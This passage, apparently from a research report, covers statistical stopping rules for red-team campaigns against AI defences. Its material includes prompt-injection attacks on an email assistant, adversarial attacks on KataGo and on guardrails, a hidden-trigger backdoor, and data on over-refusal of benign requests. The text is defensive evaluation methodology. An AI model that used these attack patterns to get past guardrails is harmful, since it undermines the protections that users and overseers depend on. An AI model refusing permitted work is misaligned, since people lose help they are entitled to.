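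The bound assumes the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true of an attacker that learns. Such an attacker rewords its last idea, so its failures come in groups. Suppose 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings succeed or fail together. The team then has 30 independent observations, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

Some cases are also harder to break than others. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, the attacker made a total of 5,400 attempts on the 27 scenarios it never broke. Those attempts alone would give an upper bound of about 0.06% on the success rate, a tenth of the 0.56% rate over all 40 scenarios. A search that happens to spend its last rounds on the harder scenarios will therefore produce a long and misleading run of failed attempts.

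Whole runs can also differ. Shen and colleagues repeated one pairing of attacker and defence three times, with thirty rounds each, and the attack success rates were 20%, 0% and 20%. The attacker succeeded in 12 of the 90 rounds, or 13%. If every round had that chance of success, a thirty-round run would have no successes only 1.4% of the time. But the attacker could draw on earlier rounds within a run, so a run that starts badly may well stay unsuccessful. A team that had made only the second run would have reported thirty straight failures against a defence that the attacker beat six times in each of the other two.

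### Estimating the chance of a new finding

A stopping rule based only on an empty streak doesn't use anything the search found before the streak began. Ecologists have a better method for a similar problem, estimating how likely it is that the next animal they trap belongs to a species they haven't yet recorded. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing, mainly to fuzzing, where a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it fail. The inputs correspond to traps, and the bugs and the parts of the code that an input reaches correspond to species.

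The best-known estimator comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. It counts the findings that have turned up exactly once, called singletons, and divides by the number of attempts:

estimated chance that the next attempt finds something new = singletons / attempts

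If many findings have turned up only once, there are probably others, about equally rare, that have not turned up yet. If every finding so far has turned up several times, the search has probably missed few others of that kind.

In the invented example, the attacker makes 300 attempts against the same defence and 24 succeed. The team sorts the successes by trick and finds nine different tricks, which succeeded 8, 5, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Five tricks succeeded only once, so the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a tenth trick is 5/300, or 1.7%. At that rate, finding one would take about 60 more attempts on average. Five is a small count, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%.

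Now suppose the same nine tricks had succeeded 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 times. The number of successes and the number of tricks are unchanged, but there are no singletons, so the estimate is zero. Some tricks may still be left to find, since 300 attempts can't rule out a rate of about 1%. But the case for stopping is much stronger than in the first version, even though the attack success rate is 8% in both.

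A stopping rule can set a minimum rate of discovery. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of ending a campaign when it reaches fewer than ten new code branches in 15 minutes. The invented team could stop when the estimate falls below one new trick per 100 attempts.

A search without any success has no singletons among its successes, so the formula gives the same result whether the system is sound or the attacker is weak. Software testers get around this by also counting the parts of the code that each input reaches. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains that a new bug is one kind of new event, so the chance that the next input triggers a new bug can't exceed the chance that it triggers anything new, which in turn can't exceed the expected number of new events. A red team could count partial effects in the same way, such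 as the assistant quoting the injected instruction or starting a forbidden action without completing it. A list of such effects will be less complete than a list of a program's branches, so the upper bound it gives deserves less trust.

Findings often arrive together, so it also matters what counts as one finding. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program that has one very long, rarely visited branch. After 99 inputs there are four singletons, and the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input enters the long branch and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code, so the estimate jumps to 10.21, which is meaningless as a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3/100. In tests on eight real programs, the median error of this version was a fifth of the older one's, and a tester who relied on the older one would have wasted seven times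 as much time before stopping. A red team should likewise count an email that combines three new tricks as one discovery.

The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its findings. If it treats every new sender's name as a new trick, almost every finding will be a singleton, and the search will never seem finished. If the categories are very broad, the search will seem finished almost at once. The team should therefore include its categories in the registration.

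A harder problem is that all these formulas assume the search draws its attempts from the same source throughout. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and vary them further, so bugs that were very unlikely to be found at the start become likely later. *STADS* reported good estimates in a preliminary study even for AFL, a well-known fuzzer of this type. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, are much more pessimistic about the standard estimators. They write that an engineer who stops when these estimators indicate an acceptable risk is "vastly misled" and might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that risk. They propose new estimators that account for this adaptation.

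An attacker that learns to break language models can distort the estimate. If it is about to work out a new approach, its past attempts understate what it will soon find. If it has settled on one trick that works, it will repeat that trick, the singletons will disappear from its recent attempts, and the estimate will fall towards zero while other weaknesses remain. The attackers in Tava's runs lost variety in a similar way. The defence also changes, and attempts against an earlier version come from a different distribution, so the team should calculate the estimate only from attempts made since it last changed the target. The estimate is then a reasonable guide to whether the same attacker should continue for another round, but not to whether the system is safe.

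### A Go program that ran out of attackers

An experiment with the board game Go shows how far the two can diverge. The openly available program KataGo plays far better than any human, but an attacker trained to exploit it had won 97% of its games against one version, using a trick that amateurs can easily counter. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this weakness in nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off. The attacker then trained against the new defender until it won most of its games or used up its computing budget.

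The loop appeared to have worked, because the final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds and lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attacks it had trained on. But two new attackers that Tseng and colleagues then trained outside the loop won 81% and 91% of their games against it. The first took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

The nine rounds had still helped the defender. The first new attacker won only 4% of games when the defender examined eight times as many positions before each move. But the last attacker from the loop itself won 59% at that setting, and 42% after a further sixteenfold increase in the defender's search.

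In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did rather badly against the defenders they had trained on. A team that stopped when the attacker no longer won would probably have stopped at one of these rounds and called the defender robust. Tseng and colleagues think these attackers had got stuck in training, because the attacker from round nine beat the defenders from all three rounds.

The experiment is old, and its win rates can't be applied to current language models. But studies from 2026 had similar results. Yang and colleagues' human expert and Huang and colleagues' refined attacks both got past defences that had done well against other attacks.

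### Fresh attackers and a justified patience

The simplest remedy is to try a new attacker before ending a search. It should start without the old one's memory or training, since otherwise it may get stuck in the same way. Three of the nine attackers in the Go loop did badly, and so did one of the three identical ACEA runs. If a third of all attackers get stuck, independently of one another, the chance that three new ones all get stuck is 1 in 27.

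Fresh attackers are not independent if they all learn in the same way. Tava's attacker narrowed in all three runs, so another restart might well have narrowed again. Changing something that affects where the search goes is better, such as the underlying model, the method, the starting point or the person in charge. Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from an early stage of training, before it had learned the known trick, and set it against a version of KataGo that the program's developer had hardened separately. It found an entirely different weakness and won 91% of its games. When they used the same starting point against the defender from their own loop, the attacker found a variant of the old trick, so changing the starting point doesn't guarantee a new kind of attack.

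A new attacker also needs enough time to become effective. One of the new Go attackers needed about 500 GPU-days before it won more than 60% of its games at a modest search setting. If a team gives each new attacker a tenth of the effort that earlier ones needed for their first success, it should expect a series of failures. The team can check the log of earlier rounds to see how long first successes took, and set the minimum effort well above that.

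The system's owner should set the patience according to the smallest discovery rate that matters to them. Suppose the invented team decides that it must not miss a trick that would turn up once in 100 attempts. According to the table, it needs 299 failed attempts in a row. With 50 attempts a round, that takes six empty rounds, well within the cap of twelve.

This assumes that every attempt tries a new idea. If the attacker tries each idea in about five wordings that succeed or fail together, the team has to count ideas instead of attempts. Testing 299 ideas then takes 1,495 attempts, or 30 rounds. Twelve rounds cover only 120 ideas, so even if the whole campaign finds nothing, the team can claim only an upper bound of 2.5% per idea. The team can either run more attempts in each round or register the weaker claim.

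The count must also restart whenever the team accepts a new defence, because the earlier attempts failed against a different system. If the team accepts a defence in round ten, it has at most two rounds, or 20 ideas, left to test it, and the bound is then about 14%. The invented team could avoid this by accepting no new defence after round six and giving the remaining rounds to fresh attackers. If the team reaches the cap before completing the required streak, it should record that it stopped because the budget ran out and state the bound that the unfinished streak supports.

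## Gates for benign performance and rules against regression

An email assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, so a stopping rule based only on attack results would count the campaign as a success. To prevent this, a team can accept a candidate only if it also passes a benign-performance gate and a regression rule. The gate limits how much performance on harmless requests may drop. The regression rule requires the candidate to keep handling the cases that earlier versions handled.

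### What counts as ordinary use

Studies such as *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) measure ordinary use in more than one way. That paper, which updates agents' security policies, defines benign utility as the share of tasks that succeed when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share that succeed when an injected instruction is present and the agent should ignore it. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the agent declines. Suppose the invented team installs a filter that deletes suspicious emails. Attacks fail and benign utility may stay the same, but the owner also loses the invoice or meeting request that came with the injected instruction, and only utility under attack measures that loss.

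A gate should count completed tasks, because counting refusals can miss most of the damage. Yang and colleagues compared defences for web applications, including Tetragon, which blocked risky operations at the operating-system level. Tetragon rejected only 1.2% of benign requests, but 12 of 64 functionality tests failed because some features needed to write files, start programs or use the network.

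A good score on benign prompts doesn't show that a defence works. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compares three filters on 1,805 benign prompts. Llama Guard rejected 33, GradSafe 3 and JBShield 1, but Llama Guard was better at stopping attacks. The paper attributes the other two filters' low counts to more permissive detection rules.

Attackers may face a similar condition. If the owner would notice that the assistant had stopped working, an attack that breaks the owner's task may not count under the threat model, which defines the attacker's abilities and goals. *SkillDRE* (2026), which rewrites the instruction files that agents use, therefore reports how often the ordinary task succeeds with and without the attack. Some agents did better under attack, partly because the rewritten instructions led them to use a tool they had previously skipped. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement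 Learning* (2026) limits its attacks during training so that the task remains solvable. If the attacker's goal is to disable the assistant, however, breaking the task is a success, so the registration has to specify whether an attack must leave the task intact.

### A hard gate or a weighted score

A hard gate rejects any candidate that fails more than a fixed number of benign tasks, however many attacks it stops. A weighted score adds the two kinds of failure together, and the team picks the candidate with the lowest total. The table compares the two methods on four versions of the invented assistant, each tested on 100 attack scenarios and 100 benign tasks.

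| Version | Validation ASR | Benign tasks newly broken | Score with equal weights | Score if a broken task counts half | Gate: at most one broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 12% | 0 | 12 | 12 | Passes |
| A | 3% | 10 | 13 | 8 | Fails |
| B | 8% | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | Passes |
| C | 5% | 2 | 7 | 6 | Fails |

Candidate A is worse than the incumbent with equal weights, but better than B if a broken task counts half. So the choice of weight can decide the result, and people rarely agree on how many broken tasks are as bad as one leaked email. If the owner knows how bad each kind of failure is, a weighted score makes better use of the data. It favors C under both weights, while the gate rejects C because of a single task.

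A single score can also hide a serious fault. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that the security company Sangfor updates while it is in use. They judge it by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the guardrail misses attacks or blocks benign traffic. On role-play attacks, the original guardrail caught 97% of harmful cases and blocked 67% of benign ones, yet its F1 score was still 84. Deployment requires a score of 95. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, a guardrail that catches every attack can block just over 10% of the benign ones and still reach 95.

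This weakness matters more in an iterated loop than in a single comparison, because a loop that keeps the best weighted score will accept any loss that the weighted gains outweigh, and it can accept another in the next round. A gate limits the total damage if the team always compares candidates with the original assistant. If the gate allowed one newly broken task but compared each candidate only with the latest incumbent, six accepted rounds could break six tasks, and every candidate would pass.

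The simplest option for the invented team is to apply the gate first and then rank the remaining candidates by ASR. Candidate C goes back for revision with a note of the two tasks it broke. An outsider can check from the log whether the team followed this rule, without accepting anyone's choice of weights.

### Sizing the gate

A gate checks that the candidate is not much worse than what it replaces, which calls for a non-inferiority test. The test assumes that the candidate is unacceptably worse unless the data rule this out (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026). "Unacceptably worse" means worse by more than a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. The team fixes the margin before seeing the data, and should choose a smaller one if mistakes would have serious consequences.

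An ordinary significance test starts from the opposite assumption, that there is no difference. With a small sample, the candidate will then usually pass, because the test can reliably detect only large differences. *BadEngram* (2026) presents an attack that plants a hidden trigger in a language model and checks that the altered model still answers ordinary questions. On 100 questions, accuracy was 87% before the change and 84% after it, which the paper calls normal sampling noise. It may well be noise, but if the two results are treated as independent samples, the upper 95% bound on the loss is about 11 points, so the test can't rule out substantial damage.

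For the invented team, the relevant number is how many benign tasks the original assistant completes and the candidate fails. If b of n tasks newly fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true share p is the value that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to b

The left side is the chance of seeing b or fewer new failures if the true share is p. With 100 tasks, the bounds are:

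| Newly failing tasks out of 100 | Upper bound on the true share | Supports "less than 5% newly broken"? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | Yes |
| 1 | 4.7% | Yes |
| 2 | 6.2% | No |
| 3 | 7.6% | No |

The observed share can therefore be well below the margin and still fail to support the claim. In Tava's study, the limit was two extra refusals on 56 harmless prompts. Two newly refused prompts would have left an upper bound of about 11% on the true share.

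A small gate also rejects many good candidates. If a candidate truly breaks 1% of tasks, it has a 74% chance of breaking no more than one of the 100. Larger gates make this error less common:

| Gate tasks | New failures allowed for a 5% margin | Chance of passing if the candidate truly breaks 1% | Chance of passing if it truly breaks 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 40% |
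| 200 | 4 | 95% | 63% |
| 400 | 12 | Over 99% | 94% |

The same calculation helps to decide whether a gate is worth running. With fewer than 59 tasks, even a perfect result can't support a margin of 5%. As with reworded attacks, similar tasks provide less evidence than the same number of distinct ones, so 100 tasks made from 20 kinds of errand in five wordings each may be worth little more than 20 tasks.

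A non-inferiority margin is hard to trust when it is chosen after the results are known. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests compressed versions of programming models on 542 tasks and calls a version non-inferior if the bound on its loss is below three percentage points, or about 16 tasks. The paper discloses that this margin was chosen after seeing the data. After a correction for testing several model sizes, two of the three p values it reports are 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit, so a slightly different margin could change the verdict.

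### Comparing the same tasks

The team should run the original assistant and the candidate on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Suppose the original completes 94 of 100 tasks and the candidate completes 93. The candidate may have broken one task and repaired none, or broken seven and repaired six. The total is the same either way, but in the second case seven of the owner's routines have stopped working.

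McNemar's test is the usual one for paired results of this kind. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains, it uses only the items on which the two systems differ, and checks whether these favour one system more often than expected by chance. It detects smaller differences than an unpaired test because item difficulty is the same for both systems. *ARGORA* (2026) uses a one-sided version to test whether a procedure corrects more wrong answers than it introduces.

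Testing for a significant difference is useful when judging an improvement, but a gate has to limit how large a regression could be. If a candidate breaks five tasks and repairs none, the two-sided McNemar test gives p = 0.06. A team could then report no significant difference, even though the upper bound on the share of newly broken tasks is 10%.

Some new failures are also noise. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 twice on the same 18 flawed problems. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but seven verdicts changed. Four rejections disappeared and three new ones appeared, although the model had not changed. On 58 other problems, only one verdict changed.

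The invented team can find its unstable tasks by running the original assistant on the gate several times before registration. Removing those tasks would make the gate less noisy but also easier to pass, because borderline requests are often the ones a new defence breaks. It is better to run every task three times on both versions and use the majority result.

### How reuse wears out the gate

The gate's 100 tasks are unused data only for the first candidate. A candidate that truly breaks 5% of tasks has a 3.7% chance of passing. If all 48 candidates in the campaign were that bad and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 84%. Real candidates resemble one another, so the chance will usually be lower, but the team would still accept any candidate that passed by luck.

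A Bonferroni correction for 48 candidates raises the bound for a perfect result on 100 tasks from 3.0% to 6.6%. The team would need at least 134 tasks, with no new failures, to support its 5% margin. Even then, the correction assumes that nobody designs new candidates around the tasks that earlier ones failed. Telling the defence writers only whether a candidate passed slows this kind of fitting but doesn't stop it.

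The gate is therefore a filter during the rounds, and the final claim should come from the 100 benign test tasks, which the team scores once. If the final incumbent newly fails at most one of them, the team can say that it breaks less than 5% of such tasks. If it newly fails more than one, the team has to report the higher bound rather than look for another candidate, because that would turn the benign test into a second gate.

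### What developers report

Developers already publish results for harmful and benign requests side by side. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke its rules, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and evaluates benign requests separately. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's model card, gives a figure of 99.78% on harmful requests for the later Claude Opus 4.5. That model refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The commentary argues that the benign figure has become more informative because the score on harmful requests has almost no room left to improve.

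The invented team's gate would not detect an increase in the refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.23%, which is less than one extra refusal in 400 tasks. Even about 1,300 benign requests without a refusal would only just give an upper bound of 0.23%. The average can also understate the effect on particular users. The additional refusals were mostly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so a security researcher would meet them much more often than 0.23% suggests. A team with such users should have a separate gate for them.

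A model that handles harmful requests better does not reliably handle benign ones better, or vice versa. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic reports that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models. A campaign that tracked only one of these measures would have recorded each model as simply a success or a failure.

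The choice of benign requests also affects the result. Llama Guard rejected 1.4% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a general collection, and 2.2% of those in OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts meant to provoke refusals. *DARWIN* (Qi, 2026) reports a pass rate of nearly 100% for a guardrail on standard benign datasets, but such datasets may contain few requests that look like attacks.

Ming and colleagues deal with this problem in their training data. For a new category of harm, such as help with gambling, all the benign examples are on the same topic, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. Otherwise the guardrail could do well just by recognising the topic. The invented team should likewise include a real notice from the IT department among its benign tasks, because a defence that has learned to ignore the fake notice may now ignore the real one too.

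### Rules against regression

A change that stops the latest attack, such as rewriting a filter's rules or retraining a model, can undo protection against an older one. To catch this, a team keeps a regression archive, a growing collection of attacks that succeeded against earlier versions, and replays the whole archive against every new candidate. If the candidate fails, the team rolls back to the incumbent and keeps it until something better passes.

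A rule against regression may allow no failures or a limited loss. Ming and colleagues allow a limited loss. After training a new version of their guardrail, they measure its F1 score on the new threat and the largest drop on any earlier threat. They deploy the new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and its score on any earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data and tries again. In all other cases, a corrective stage of reinforcement learning follows. A threat that fails twice goes to a human team, which happened with one of 15 threats between April and June 2026.

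Each round trains a fresh model from the same base on all the data kept so far. This makes rollback easy, because a rejected round doesn't affect the next one. Continuing from the latest version would take less compute, but an undetected fault could then persist in later rounds.

The five-point limit applies to the change since the previous version, so the score on an early threat could in theory fall 30 points over six rounds. In practice the losses were small. The score for attacks written in classical Chinese fell from 96.7 to 95.2 over three rounds and ended at 96.2. The rule also covers only the threats added in earlier rounds. On OpenAIM, one of six general benchmarks tracked separately, the score fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in a single round, then recovered to 77.0 in the next. Comparing each candidate with the best score of any accepted version would keep small losses from adding up, and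 including the general benchmarks in the rule would extend it to ordinary screening.

### The price of zero tolerance

Zero tolerance has an obvious appeal, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. But its cost rises with the size of the archive if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a success for 1% of attacks that failed. A sound candidate that stops all 100 archived attacks then passes with probability

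0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

| Archived attacks | Chance that a sound candidate passes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |

The archive grows during the campaign, so the rule becomes stricter even if the candidates are as good as before. A team that doesn't know this may stop because it thinks the candidates can't be improved further, when the judge's errors are causing the rejections.

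The fix that needs the fewest extra scorings is to have the judge score each archived attack once and rescore only the reported successes. If the two errors are independent, the judge scores a failed attack as a success both times with a probability of 0.01%, and the sound candidate passes 99% of the time. This adds about one scoring per candidate. Taking the majority of three scorings for every attack passes the sound candidate 97% of the time and triples the number of scorings.

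Repeating the judgment doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake on the same answer every time. The second opinion must then come from a different model, a fixed check such as whether an email left the account, or a person. At about one false alarm per candidate, a person would read about 48 transcripts over the whole campaign, which is manageable.

Requiring confirmation can also make the team miss real regressions. A judge that detects 90% of successful attacks will detect the same one twice only 81% of the time, if its errors are independent. The loss is much larger if the team repeats the attack instead of the scoring, because an attack that works half the time will succeed twice in a row only a quarter of the time. The team should therefore rescore the original answer and treat one confirmed success as a failure of the candidate, even if the attack doesn't work again.

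A regression test can miss attacks that succeed only occasionally. If an archived attack still works in 10% of attempts, a single replay will miss it 90% of the time, and the team needs 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Replaying every attack that many times takes a lot of compute, so the team can reserve this for the attacks that would do the most damage.

Instead of confirming reported failures, the invented team could allow a few. If it tolerated three reported attack successes out of 100, a sound candidate would pass 98% of the time, but a candidate with three real vulnerabilities would also get through. Tolerating a set rate of failures suits a classifier that screens large amounts of traffic and will always make some errors. For known attacks that can empty someone's mailbox, it is better to reject any candidate with a confirmed failure.

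### JANUS: every archived attack must fail

JANUS, the system of Yang and colleagues, applies zero tolerance to web applications that rebuild program objects from data sent by users. An attacker who manipulates that data can make the application run commands or change files. Starting from one known exploit, an attacking agent searches for variants, and a defending agent configures protections at the gateway, in the application and in the operating system. In symbols, the acceptance condition from the first section requires of a new configuration π that

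ω(x, π) = 0 for every attack x in the archive, and BPR(π) ≥ 100%, and ΔL₉₅(π) ≤ 10%

Here ω is 1 if an independent check finds that the attack reached its goal and 0 if it did not. BPR is the share of each deployment's 12 benign workflows that pass, and ΔL₉₅ is the increase in 95th-percentile response time. If the check is inconclusive for an attack, the candidate fails. A new attack enters the archive only if it also works without the defence, so an attack that never worked doesn't count in the defender's favour.

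Zero tolerance is practical here because a program, not a language model, judges the result. It restores the application to a fixed state, replays the attack and checks for its effects, such as a changed file. Yang and colleagues also refuse to accept a successful attack in exchange for more usefulness, because each archived attack is a proven exploit.

A run on the automation server Jenkins shows how the archive is used. The first defence blocked requests that contained the name of a dangerous class of objects, and the attacker got past it by encoding the name differently. The second defence checked the name after decoding. JANUS accepted this defence only after it blocked both attacks and passed the benign workflows. Four further variants of the attack failed against it.

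The rounds end when the budget runs out, when two consecutive rounds find no new verified bypass, or when the attacker has tried every eligible entry in its catalogue. Yang and colleagues warn that none of these conditions proves that no bypass exists. Nine of the 16 runs ended after two empty rounds, and five ended when the catalogue was exhausted. A round allows 75 queries by default, so two empty rounds include at most 150 failed attempts. Even if all 150 were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 2%.

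The remaining two runs used up their budgets with an attack in the archive that no acceptable configuration could stop. In one of them, the attack wrote to a file location the application needed for normal work, so blocking the attack would have failed the benign gate. With a weighted score, the loop could have accepted either the attack or the benign failure and reported a finished defence. JANUS recorded a failure, and Yang and colleagues kept both runs in their results, using the last configuration that had passed.

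Once frozen, the configurations were tested on 64 held-out attacks, four per deployment, and 64 unused functionality tests. Three automated attackers not used in the rounds also tried to break each of the 16 deployments, for a total of 48 attacker-deployment pairs. The comparison included a set of firewall rules (ModSecurity), two tools that monitor the application from inside (Datadog RASP and OpenRASP), and Kintsugi, which places restrictions at chosen points in the application's code.

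| Defence | Held-out attacks that succeeded | Functionality tests passed | Pairs breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity | 55.0% | 88.3% | 32 of 45 |
| OpenRASP | 50.0% | 96.9% | 32 of 48 |
| Datadog RASP | 48.4% | 96.9% | 29 of 48 |
| Kintsugi | 20.3% | 95.3% | 17 of 48 |
| Tetragon | 18.8% | 81.2% | 18 of 48 |
| JANUS | 6.2% | 98.4% | 5 of 48 |

JANUS's advantage over the other defences is too large to be an accident of one run. Across three repetitions, 3, 4 and 5 of the 64 held-out attacks succeeded against it. When the attackers could read the defence's configuration, they breached 10 of 48 pairs for JANUS and at least 23 for each of the others.

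The evidence about new deployments is much weaker. All four successful attacks and all five breaches occurred in the same three deployments, so the useful count is 3 of 16 deployments, with an upper bound of about 42%. The benign pass rate of 98.4% is also less certain than it looks. One failure in 64 tests gives an upper bound of 7% on the failure rate, and for a single deployment, passing all 12 workflows during the rounds gives an upper bound of only 22%.

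One of those three deployments had passed every condition. The attack that later succeeded there used a route already in the archive, but with different contents. An archive therefore protects against the recorded attacks but may not protect against similar ones. On the 14 deployments where JANUS met its conditions, the held-out attacks on routes the attacker had never found all failed, so in this case the protection extended well beyond the archive.

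### RvB: later defences against earlier attacks

Huang and colleagues used no such archive rule in their system RvB, but they did replay earlier attacks against later versions of their chatbot guardrail. After each round, the defender wrote new filtering rules based on the attacks that had just succeeded. For guardrail i and the attacks that had succeeded in round j, where j is no later than i, they calculated

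cross-round efficacy(i, j) = attacks from round j that guardrail i blocks / all successful attacks from round j

The results form a grid with one row (i) for each round's attacks and one column (j) for each guardrail version. A row shows whether later versions still stop old attacks. The diagonal, where i equals j, shows how well each version stops the attacks it was written against.

Huang and colleagues report that later versions of the guardrail did better against old attacks, and conclude that it did not forget what it had learned. But a higher overall block rate can hide regressions on individual attacks. If one version blocks 16 of 20 old attacks and the next blocks 17, the newer version may have blocked three that the earlier one missed and missed two that it blocked. Only replaying the attacks and recording each result would show this, and a rule that tolerates no regressions would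 then reject the newer version.

The final defence rate of 45% is the share of harmful goals in the last round that the attacker failed to achieve against guardrail 3, the version before the last update. A team that saw only this figure would not know whether that update stopped the attacks that had just succeeded.

To check for excessive blocking, Huang and colleagues generated three benign prompts for each harmful one, and they describe the false-positive rate as near 0%. Such a rate is weaker evidence when there are few prompts. With 20 harmful prompts, for example, there would be 60 benign ones, and even if the guardrail blocked none of them, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 4.9%, just inside a 5% margin. The evidence would also be weaker if benign prompts generated from the same harmful one resemble each other, as they may.

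In the part of RvB that repairs a web application, the score includes a benign check because a repair counts only if the attack fails and the service still works. The stopping rule is less sensitive to regression. Rounds end after five, or earlier if the number of vulnerabilities stays the same for three rounds in a row. That number can stay the same because nothing changed or because each repair reopened an older vulnerability, so a team that adopts this rule should compare the lists of vulnerabilities as well as the counts.

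## Stopping rounds of preference training

A bad round of preference training is harder to undo than a bad filter. The team can remove a filter later, but every later round of training builds on the model that the bad round produced. The team therefore needs to notice when another round is likely to do harm, which the easiest scores to watch often don't show.

### One round, step by step

Iterated preference optimisation repeats the preference round from the first section, with a judge or reward model as the ranker that picks each pair. After each round, the trained model also becomes the reference for measuring change in the next round.

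*POET* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this loop to train a language model that rewrites short requests into fuller prompts for an image generator. Each round starts with a new sample of requests, and the model writes several versions of each request. The generator turns every version into a picture, and a judge compares each picture with all the others. A version gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. The versions with the highest and lowest totals form the training pair.

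Most such loops train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt x with preferred output y⁺ and rejected output y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to an output, and π₀ is the probability under the reference model, which stays frozen during the round. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred output has become since the round began, and the second does the same for the rejected output. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to the second. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

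At the start of a round, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1, a common choice, doubling the probability of the preferred output and halving that of the rejected output lowers the loss only to 0.63. Training can therefore change the model a lot before the loss levels off.

Resetting the reference each round lets the model move further still, because β then limits the movement in each round but not the total. If a round trains to its optimum, it multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward implied by the ranker's choices. After T rounds with the same ranker, the factor is proportional to exp(T·r/β). Three rounds at β = 0.1 can move the model as far as one round at β = 0.033.

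### How the ranker's errors build up

By the same formula, a small bias compounds over rounds. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the ranker prefers the more polite one 52.5% of the time. In the preference model behind DPO, this corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1. With β = 0.1, one round multiplies the odds of the polite answer relative to the other by 2.7, three rounds by 20, and six rounds by about 400. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the effect will be smaller, but it still accumulates.

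As some outputs become more likely, the model's samples also become more alike. The ranker then compares nearly equal outputs, so its errors decide more of the pairs. Outputs that the model no longer produces can't appear in any pair, so later rounds are unlikely to bring them back. The attackers in Tava's study lost variety under a different training method, but they too trained on their own successes.

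Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how random labelling errors affect later rounds. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for three rounds with 12,000 training examples. Between rounds, the model wrote new outputs and a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score, ranked them. Fu and Xue then swapped the preferred and rejected outputs in a fixed share of pairs. GPT-4.1-nano judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training:

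| Share of pairs swapped | Win rate after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The best round therefore depends on label quality. With clean labels, stopping after two rounds would have been too early. With 10% or 30% of pairs swapped, the second round was the best, and with half or more swapped, later rounds only made the results worse.

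The drop from 61.5% to 59.7% is not convincing by itself, because the difference between two such win rates on about 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of roughly two points. Two other measures, also with 10% of pairs swapped, fell further. The win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's own answers, adjusted for length because judges tend to favour longer answers, fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three. On 1,000 prompts from a different collection, the win rate against the original model fell from 57.4% to 51.1%.

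The reward model that ranked the pairs also scored the third model lower than the second, at 0.589 compared with 0.621. If the third model had learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, its score should have risen. Wrong labels or unstable training are more likely causes.

A falling score can also mean the training setup needs repair. Fu and Xue replaced the reference model with a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far, and learned the weights from preference pairs. With the labels swapped in 10% of pairs, the length-adjusted win rate reached 38.8% in round three. With 70% swapped, the repair couldn't make up for the wrong labels, and the win rate against the original model still fell to 46.4%.

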